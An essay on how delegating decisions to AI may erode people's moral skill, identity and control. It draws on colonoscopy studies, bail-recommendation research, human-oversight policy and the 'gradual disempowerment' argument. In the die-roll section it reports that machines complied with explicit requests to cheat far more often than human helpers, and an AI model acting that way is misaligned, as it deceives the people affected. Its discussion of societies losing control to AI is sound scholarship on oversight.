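In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people acquire virtues by acting, as builders learn by building, whereas they have sight before they use it. People become just by doing just things, and bad practice can make them worse. He also says that the young can be excellent at geometry but not practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases, which take years to get to know.

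A new benefits clerk knows the thirty-day rule but not what to look for in a hospital letter. She accepts some late claims and refuses others, her supervisor corrects her, and a tribunal sometimes overturns a refusal. After a few hundred claims, she sees at once that someone who left hospital on day 38 and filed on day 41 was quick. Suppose she decides 200 late claims a year until a program takes over all but 10. She then needs twenty years to see as many as she once saw in one. At that rate, experienced clerks get out of practice and new ones never learn to judge these claims. When the ministry asks one of them to check the program's refusals, she may be unable to tell which ones are wrong, since checking a refusal takes much the same ability as deciding the claim.

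This account assumes that people learn to decide cases well by deciding them, which is doubtful if they never find out how their decisions turned out. A clerk seldom hears what happened to the people she refused. Grove and Meehl found that experience made little difference to experts' accuracy, and most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than a points system. Some offices may therefore lose little wisdom by delegating decisions. But if a program decided every case, no new judges would learn to match the few who did better than the program.

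Aristotle also says that people can forget a piece of reasoning but not practical wisdom. If he is right, delegation is more dangerous for a law student who will never have to decide a hard case than for a judge who has decided thousands.

### Vallor on moral deskilling

Deskilling means losing an ability, or never gaining it, because a system does the work that would have exercised it. In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Green applies the term to moral decisions and credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She borrowed the term from sociologists who had studied how factory machines made skilled workers' know-how worthless.

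Vallor's clearest example is war. A soldier who has to decide whether to fire can learn restraint and learn to recognise when someone is trying to surrender. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she argues that automated weapons could take away this practice. She thinks the risk remains even if armies keep a "human on the loop", meaning a person who watches the weapon and can stop it but makes very few of the decisions.

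Vallor doesn't think that technology always has this effect. New machines also created new skills in factories, and she thinks they could do the same for moral skills. A robot that lifts and washes an old man might leave his daughter with enough time and patience to talk to him, but it might also allow her to stop visiting. Vallor doubts that markets and culture will produce the better result by themselves. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (Vallor, 2017), she goes further and holds that the only acceptable use of AI is to help people grow in wisdom and goodness. That seems too strict, since a program that pays benefits on time is worth having even if it doesn't make anyone wiser.

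Some philosophers doubt that virtue is a skill, because virtue requires wanting to act well. A teacher who misspells a word on purpose can still spell, but an official who knowingly treats a claimant unjustly lacks virtue, however well he understands justice. In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, Stichter replies that motivation matters to skill too. Psychologists have found that people need it to become and remain experts, and we can judge skilled people by their commitment to the purpose of their work. If he is right, delegation could harm a clerk's judgement both by reducing her practice and by giving her less reason to care about getting claims right.

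Hovd (2023) disagrees with Vallor, arguing in *Tools of war and virtue* that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good character. The Dutch tax office illustrates this well, although its trouble was not mainly technological. Its legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had not lost her moral skill, but the office did not act on her warning.

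Much of the case for moral deskilling rests on an analogy with other skills. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* starts from the claim that automating a task in other fields reduces people's skill at it, and asks whether the same will happen to moral judgement. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), most writing on moral deskilling is still conceptual, with few measurements. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on the evidence about other skills, some of the best of which comes from doctors.

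### Doctors and an AI that finds polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of her performance is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The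 margin of error for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, and the drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Nobody had assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, so another change that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas.

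On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also lower than before, though chance could explain the gap. Randomised trials have found that such systems raise detection by about 8 percentage points, so a low rate even with AI suggests that the patients or the pace of work had changed. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that some trials overrated AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whom AI had already made worse. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination stayed the same.

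Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more:

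| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was taken away, neither group was detectably better or worse than before they had used it. The inexperienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which may have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors are a better comparison with the Polish study. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after using AI than before, with a margin of error from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The odds fell by about 31 per cent in the Polish study, which is outside that range, but that study counted adenomas rather than polyps.

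The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. This would fit Budzyń and colleagues' explanation that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma within three months. Inattention can still harm patients, but it is easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

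Other results are mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. This supports Vallor's hope that technology can build skill as well as erode it, but the study included only six doctors.

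### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation may also affect how honestly people behave. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked 597 people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. They paid one US cent for each point reported, so an honest person could expect about 35 cents, and someone who reported a six every time would get 60.

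The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or have a machine do it, and varied how people instructed the machine. Some wrote explicit rules, such as "if I roll a two, report a six". Others chose the examples the machine would learn from, which could be honest or biased. A third group set only a general goal, which could favour accuracy or profit.

About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls, compared with about three-quarters of those who had to write explicit rules for a machine and fewer than one in five of those who only set it a goal. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the research, found the effects of examples and goals whether people chose to delegate or had to, so dishonest people's preference for delegating cannot fully explain them.

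A vague goal lets people benefit from a lie without stating it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Similarly, a ministry can tell a program to recover more overpayments without writing down how many people it is willing to bill wrongly. When people asked outright for cheating, machines complied far more often than human helpers did, and explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not stop it.

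The experiment assigned instructions at random, so the groups presumably had much the same character to begin with. It therefore shows that some ways of delegating make dishonesty easier, but not that delegation makes people dishonest. If Aristotle is right about habit, someone who gives such instructions every day may become less honest over time, but Köbis and colleagues did not follow anyone long enough to find out. Either way, requiring explicit instructions might prevent some of the harm.

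Character could also change across a population without any individual changing. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them in their dealings with one another. Each person's preferences stay fixed, but the agents change what people can do, and therefore which preferences help them do well. The more successful preferences then spread. For example, honest people might once have prospered because others trusted them. If everyone's agent is honest, a dishonest person may be trusted just as much, and honesty no longer gives anyone an advantage. This is a theoretical possibility, and there is no evidence yet that it is happening.

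Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the die-roll experiment measures practical wisdom. The colonoscopy studies concern the detection of adenomas, which a laboratory can confirm, and ten rolls of a die test only whether someone will lie for a few cents. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) comes closer. Participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and it influenced their judgement whether or not it came with an argument. But the experiment tested influence on a single occasion, not whether people lose the ability to judge for themselves. Testing that would require following officials for years and comparing how well those with and without a program handled unfamiliar cases. The researchers would also have to agree on which cases the officials had handled wisely.

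### Choices people can call their own

Delegating decisions may change people's identities even if they keep their abilities. Identity here means what sort of person someone is, as she and others see her, not whether she remains the same human being over time.

The philosopher Marya Schechtman argues in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that people make themselves who they are by understanding their lives as stories. The story has to fit the facts, and a person has to be able to explain parts of it when asked. A woman who gave up law to nurse her father learns something about herself from the decision if she can explain why she made it. She learns much less if her only reason is that an AI assistant recommended it. Some of Claude's users seem to have felt this on a small scale when they wrote that a message it had drafted "wasn't me".

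The obvious reply is that people's stories have always contained much that they did not choose. Nobody chooses their parents or first language, and many people have fought in wars because the state called them up. People make such things their own by what they do with them afterwards. The philosopher Galen Strawson says that he doesn't experience his life as a story, and believes that many people live well without doing so. People have also given up many skills, such as baking their own bread, without any crisis of identity.

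These replies defeat the claim that people must make all their choices themselves. They are less effective against the narrower claim that people must make the choices they mention when they explain who they are, such as whom they married, what they refused to do and whom they forgave. People can take advice on all of these, and the choices are still their own if they understand why they were right for them. But someone who leaves a hundred such choices to an assistant and can't explain any of them has a life story that reflects little of who she is. An unchosen event such as a war is different because it usually forces people to make further choices of their own.

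### Agents and patients

In a 2019 article on robots, Danaher describes a "crisis of moral patiency". A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for the result. A moral patient is someone whose interests count morally, such as a baby. Most adults are both. Danaher fears that as machines take over work, care and decisions, people will have fewer occasions to act and less will to do so. They would then live mainly as patients, receiving the good things that machines provide. Susienka has a similar worry about people who outsource grave decisions. Danaher thinks the change would undermine societies that expect their members to take responsibility and govern themselves.

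Being served does not necessarily make people passive. Servants did nearly everything for European aristocrats, and some of them idled while others governed or wrote books. A disabled woman whose assistants dress her and drive her to work can do more because of their help. An AI assistant would also have given the claimant who filed late more agency, since she could have used it to claim from her hospital bed.

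The aristocrats, though, still had something important to do. Danaher's fear is more convincing about a society in which machines also make the important decisions, and make them better, so that what people do makes little difference. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he suggests that people could turn to games, setting themselves challenges and becoming good at meeting them. Games can develop skill and perseverance, but they give little practice in answering for what one does to other people, since a chess player who blunders harms nobody else. Family and friendship would still give plenty of that practice, unless people delegated those too.

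### The standing of a judge

Many people draw part of their identity from a role. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), distinguish the dignity that everyone has as a human being, which no technology can reduce, from social dignity, which depends on a person's standing. A stranger who spits near a judge without knowing she is one insults her as a person but not as a judge. Her standing as a judge comes from her appointment and independence, from courtroom rituals, and from how well she does her work. Weighing evidence and giving reasons are essential parts of that work.

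Tamez and Symons fear that a judge will become an overseer of software's output if the software provides the answers. She may also look passive if she follows it, and defensive or irrational if she rejects it. They would allow such software, but want its suggestions to come with explanations and judges to have the last word. They also want judges to keep consulting colleagues, because a respected colleague can press a judge to reconsider. A program can produce counterarguments too, but a judge can ignore them without embarrassment.

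Scribes lost standing once most people could write, and few would undo mass literacy for their sake. Tamez and Symons accept that it might be good for some roles to lose dignity. They also recall that Richard Posner, a former appeal judge, was dismayed by how his colleagues treated people who came to court without a lawyer, so judges do not always live up to their standing.

Tamez and Symons consider the objection that fairer decisions would be worth some loss of status for judges. They answer that the tools don't yet bring enough benefit to justify that loss. This answer is weak where the benefit is large. If courts really could use a program to jail far fewer defendants without more of them missing court, as Kleinberg and colleagues estimated, the pride of judges would be a poor reason to refuse it. Tamez and Symons argue more convincingly that the public has an interest in reasons, since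 people who lose a case need something they can understand and dispute. But this argument is about what courts owe citizens, and it would hold even if no judge cared about her standing.

Even so, a judge who spends her days signing drafts, as a referee might under Nevada's plan for benefit appeals, keeps her title but loses most of what made her proud of it. Scribes could move into other respected work, but Tamez and Symons expect AI to affect teachers, doctors and lawyers as well. If many valued roles lose their substance at once, the scribes' example is less reassuring, because people will have fewer respected jobs to move into.

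### Whether moral judgement is like arithmetic

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) acknowledges that some tasks do become obsolete, such as navigating by the stars or calculating with logarithm tables. But Yao warns that an exercise no longer needed for its result can still be useful for forming judgement. Students may no longer need to write essays to produce text, but writing them may be how they learn what counts as evidence.

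Losing moral judgement would also be harder to notice than losing arithmetic. People can check one calculator against another, and a sailor whose satellite navigation fails will find out by missing the harbour. If people can no longer tell cruelty from firmness, no instrument will detect the loss. People could use payslips to show that Robodebt's debts were false, but the Dutch rule worked exactly as intended. To see what was wrong with it, somebody had to recognise that reclaiming €10,000 over a missing €100 was out of all proportion.

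Moral judgement helps people choose their purposes, unlike arithmetic, which serves any purpose they give it. Yao imagines an AI that perfectly performs every task it is given a goal for, but has no authority to decide what the goal should be. People would still have to set goals, ask for reasons, contest decisions and refuse to comply with them. Yao calls the loss of such abilities "capacity dissolution", and thinks it can happen even while specialists keep their skills and the results look excellent. Yao assumes that no machine could rightfully choose the goals, so the argument will not persuade someone who thinks a wise enough machine could.

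A person who sees a sum can reach for a calculator, but moral problems are often harder to spot. She has to notice that a colleague feels humiliated before she can ask anyone what to do about it. The value of some moral acts also depends on who decides to do them. While a sum is just as correct if a machine works it out, an apology is worth less if an assistant's reminder prompted it and the person feels no regret.

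People who delegate some moral decisions won't necessarily lose their moral judgement altogether. They have always relied on laws, priests and friends, and ordinary life still gives them plenty of practice. A clerk who no longer decides late claims still brings up her children and quarrels with her neighbours, so even on Mill's view her judgement gets some exercise. She is more likely to lose the judgement that her job taught her, and bringing up children won't teach her to find the bad refusals among ten thousand benefit decisions.

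## Whether human control lasts once decisions are delegated

Most plans for automated government leave it to people to find the bad refusals. The machine recommends a decision, and an official makes the final one and is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. This compromise seems to combine consistent calculation with the judgement of someone who can make exceptions, but it works only if officials keep using their own judgement after seeing a recommendation, and if the public keeps enough power to change the arrangement when it goes wrong.

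### Why agreeing is easier

An opinion article in The National about Abu Dhabi's plans for its workforce describes a hypothetical caseworker who used to read every request in full. Now a program adds a recommendation to each one. She can accept it in seconds, but to overrule it she has to work out what is wrong and defend a different decision. Over time she reads the requests less closely. When the program recommends refusing someone who missed a deadline because they were in hospital, she accepts without noticing that the case needed an exception.

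Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking. An official may act wrongly because the system recommended it, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies in which the bias persisted even after people had been trained and told to check. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Explanations of a system's recommendations did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust a wrong recommendation more. Those studies date from before officials could ask a chatbot for its reasons. The problem may have got worse since then, because a language model can write a plausible defence of almost any refusal.

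Deferring to a program is often sensible, which makes it harder to prevent. Suppose again that a clerk decides 90 of every 100 late claims correctly and a program 97, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about roughly 12 of the 100, and the clerk will be right about fewer than 3 of those. As with Raz's adviser, the office gains nothing from the program if she overrules it whenever they disagree, and her review adds nothing if she never does. To be useful, she has to recognise the few she has right among the 12, which is harder than deciding the claims herself.

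Officials don't always defer to machines. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges differ widely in how closely they follow risk scores, and follow them inconsistently for different types of defendant. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied often overruled the program, but only one in ten did better by doing so. Officials who can't tell good advice from bad may reject good advice as well as follow bad advice.

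### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

An official may also agree with a machine because doing so protects her from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright (2025), studies this motive separately from the effect of the information a machine provides. In Kentucky, court staff used a checklist to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Staff could tell the judge the level, but not the exact score, in a phone call lasting a few minutes.

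In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, and the risk scoring stayed the same. Judges already knew the risk levels, so if they had cared only about that information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. She also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap had been 6.5 points before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". She attributes the other 6.2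 points to the recommendation, an increase of about 40 per cent over the 16 per cent rate among defendants just above the cut-off.

Even that figure might be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that they had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in these marginal cases.

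She explains the change with a simple model of blame. Suppose a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released without money bail, and the judge counts the blame she would get for it as 10. Her expected loss from releasing him is 2. If she demands money bail, there is a 50 per cent chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, which she counts as 3, so her expected loss is 1.5 and she demands the money. The model assumes that nobody blames her for misconduct after a harsh decision. If the recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, so that hers falls from 10 to 7, her expected loss from leniency is only 1.4, and she releases him even though her opinion of him has not changed.

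Blame probably matters to judges. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only if the judge is lenient. Judges also became more lenient towards people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and the risk level could hardly have given them new information about these people. But the figures fit other explanations too. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because they now had to give a reason for disagreeing, even though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

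Kentucky judges were still rejecting the recommendation more than half the time after the law, if the share of these defendants who avoided money bail rose from 31 per cent to about 46 per cent. An earlier brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people went to jail. That is compatible with the rise in releases without money bail, since some of the people released might have managed to pay it.

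People as a whole kept control in Kentucky too, since judges lost some influence but elected legislators gained it. Recommending leniency only for scores below 4 would have matched the judges' existing habits, but the legislators set the cut-off at 14 because they wanted fewer people in jail. A supporter of democracy may well approve. However, an official could influence decisions in the same way by changing a cut-off without telling anyone. In a benefits office, the effect would be to make decisions harsher. An auditor may find a wrong payment, but a wrong refusal can go unnoticed unless the claimant appeals. Refusing is therefore already safer for the clerk, and a recommendation to refuse gives her an excuse to do it.

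### Human oversight as an excuse

Ben Green argues that a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes people comfortable with programs they would otherwise have rejected. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on the oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does. Another 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green thinks the evidence on how people use algorithms supports none of these approaches.

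Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about the COMPAS risk score. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may never change a sentence. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, and Green thinks it should have settled them before letting judges see the scores.

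Oversight can also move the blame to the wrong person. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the chief of police all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen to buy the system and had little power over it. Weizenbaum feared that nobody would be responsible for a machine's output. In Detroit the investigators were held responsible, while the people who had chosen the system avoided blame.

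Green would require an agency to justify a program in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human checks work, and would then let the public review and approve the plan. Under this rule, Nevada would have had to show that a referee can find the errors in a draft ruling in five minutes. The requirement is useful, and a ministry could meet it by planting known errors in some files and counting how many its staff catch. But democratic review can also fail. The Dutch parliament passed the childcare law, and Australian ministers approved Robodebt based on a false description. Green also mentions an exception to his generally pessimistic account, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors. Human checks can work in some offices, which is a reason to test them in each one.

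### How a whole society could lose control

An office that checks its programs well still belongs to a government and an economy that may be coming to depend less on people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any machine seizing power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they could not function without people's work, taxes and cooperation.
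2. AI may come to do most of this work better and more cheaply.
3. Competition rewards companies and states that replace people, and punishes those that hold back.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and votes and other formal controls lose much of the force behind them.
5. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in others, so the process may become impossible to reverse.

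A ruler who needs soldiers and taxpayers has to give them something in return. A strike by benefits clerks works because the office can't pay anyone without them. If a state drew its money mainly from taxes on AI companies, and programs ran its offices and police, strikes and tax revolts would put little pressure on it. Citizens could still vote, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear.

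Competition makes it hard to delegate only some decisions. Suppose a shipping company lets an AI agent draft contracts, then sign those under £10,000, then sign all of them because a rival's agent answers customers in a minute while the company's own managers take a day. Each change saves money, the company could undo it at the time, and no one ever decides that the company should run without human judgement. Ten years later, undoing all the changes would mean finding managers who know how to negotiate, when few people have had the practice.

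On this account, making each AI system do what its owner wants isn't enough. The process could continue even if the shipping company's agent and its rival's were both perfectly obedient. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and that it could even end in human extinction if people lost the power to secure the resources they need.

States that live on oil revenue partly test the first step of the argument. Several have given their citizens comfort but very little say in government, which fits the argument. But Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil and still is one. Institutions that people built while they had leverage can apparently survive the loss of at least some of it, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work as nurses, soldiers and tax inspectors.

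### Whether owners and voters would stay in charge

One objection is that somebody would remain in power. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that governments may lose their incentive to look after citizens whose work they don't need. But it argues that if AI systems follow instructions, the heads of governments and AI companies will keep giving them. The danger would then be that a few people hold nearly all the power, not that everyone loses it.

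A survey of AI experts gives this some support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths) from competition between AI developers or states at 16.6 per cent if governments and companies carried on as before. With practical safeguards in place, they put it at no more than 10 per cent, but they put the chance of a catastrophe from the concentration of power above 10 per cent. These are opinions about a short period, and the study counted only races that lead to unsafe AI, which is narrower than the pressure on the shipping company.

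The objection is not very comforting for most citizens, because someone with no influence over an oligarchy is hardly freer than someone with no influence over a machine. Pettit would say that both are dominated. But the objection does affect what citizens should do, because they can use familiar tools such as competition law, taxes and limits on executive power against a small group of owners, provided they use them in time.

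Ordinary people might also keep power through property. Many own shares, often through pension funds, and they could vote to replace managers whose AI agents work against them. They would not have to coordinate much, because each shareholder has a selfish reason to keep control. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership is enough. In an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he expects investors to ask why they should pay to educate people when machines bring a better return. He compares today's owners with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. He says the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others.

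The comparison with the landed aristocracy is only partly convincing. Some landowners did very well out of industry, like the Duke of Bridgewater, who built a canal to sell the coal from his estate. Those who declined held their wealth in land, whereas a pension fund today can buy shares in AI companies. The many people whose only assets are their skills and perhaps a house are more like the aristocrats who declined. The aristocrats' decline was also gentle, because society still respected their property. Owners who had to rely on machines for information about their companies, and on other machines to enforce their rights, would have less protection.

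Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include every process that would make things worse but none that would resist it, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising, passing laws and refusing to buy things. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people must still decide to walk through. He also expects the fear of advanced AI to disrupt societies before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

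Jedlička is right that the outcome isn't fixed, but people usually resist when something provokes them, and the routine renewal of a software contract is unlikely to provoke them. Robodebt lasted more than four years even though it was sending people false debts. A program that paid benefits correctly would cause much less anger, even if citizens had no practical way to run the benefits system without it. The backlash he expects could also do harm, for instance if a frightened public gave a single ministry control of all AI.

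### Four ways to divide decisions

Machines advising while people decide is only one way to share the work. The main alternatives protect different things:

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| People set the aims and machines apply them | Consistency and public control of the rules | Nobody may look at an unusual case |
| Machines decide and people hear appeals | Speed, with a remedy for those who complain | Those who don't appeal get nothing |
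| People decide first and then see the machine's advice | Independent judgement and practice | Nearly as much staff time as having no machine |
| The law reserves some decisions to people | Recognition respect, and a person who answers for the result | More errors where machines are better |

Kentucky's experience is indirect evidence about the first arrangement. Legislators changed what happened to thousands of defendants by attaching a recommendation to a score, so people who set general aims can have real influence. Judges rejected most of the recommendations, so the change would have been much larger if a program had applied the rule instead. The harm would also have been much larger if the legislators had been wrong, as Robodebt showed.

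Appeals cost little, but many people never make one, and those who do may lose their home before the decision is corrected. Green adds that the official who hears the appeal may be no better at assessing the program than anyone else. Appeals work best when the claimant has new information, such as the dates of a hospital stay.

Green cites some experimental support for making people decide before they see the advice: people who had to commit to a preliminary answer made better use of an algorithm. He recommends further research. The benefit can be large. In the earlier example, the clerk gets 90 claims in a hundred right and the program gets 97. Suppose their mistakes are independent, and a second official examines only the 12 or so claims on which they disagree and decides nine in ten of those correctly. The office then makes about 1.5 mistakes per hundred claims, half as many as the program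 alone. Both assumptions are optimistic, because the same missing fact may mislead the clerk and the program, and the disputed claims are likely to be the difficult ones.

Having officials decide every case as well as the program would cancel most of the savings, but they could decide a sample. A ministry with 100,000 appeals a year would need about nine full-time officials to decide a random 5 per cent of them, at three hours each, without seeing the program's answers. The officials would stay in practice, and the ministry could look for the program's mistakes in the cases where they disagreed with it.

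Reserving a decision for people protects things that accuracy can't replace, such as the reciprocity that Tasioulas values in criminal trials. But it could sacrifice a lot of accuracy in bail decisions, given how badly most judges did in Angelova and colleagues' study. The loss may be smaller when deciding what counts as "good cause", because there is often no agreed answer that a machine could get right more often. A company that keeps people in charge by choice may also lose business to one that doesn't, so human control is more likely to last if the law requires it of everybody.

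*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests deciding how much of a task to delegate based partly on how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo it, how easily someone can check the result, and how far success is a matter of opinion. By those standards, a program can safely renew a driving licence. Refusing the woman who claimed on day 41 is different, because she might lose her home without the money, and nobody can check "good cause" the way they can check a date.

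Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many AI agents one person can oversee without getting tired and missing too much. Under the Emirati plan, other agents help with the auditing. They won't get tired, but if the same company built them from the same model as the agents they audit, they may overlook the same things.

A ministry could combine these arrangements by letting a program accept late claims and requiring a person to decide every refusal. A wrong acceptance costs public money, but most people would mind that less than a wrong refusal. The official should not see the program's recommendation, but she will soon work it out if she receives only the claims that the program would refuse. The ministry would have to mix in some that the program would accept, and pay her to read those too. When money is short, the ministry could easily stop including them, because no claimant would notice.
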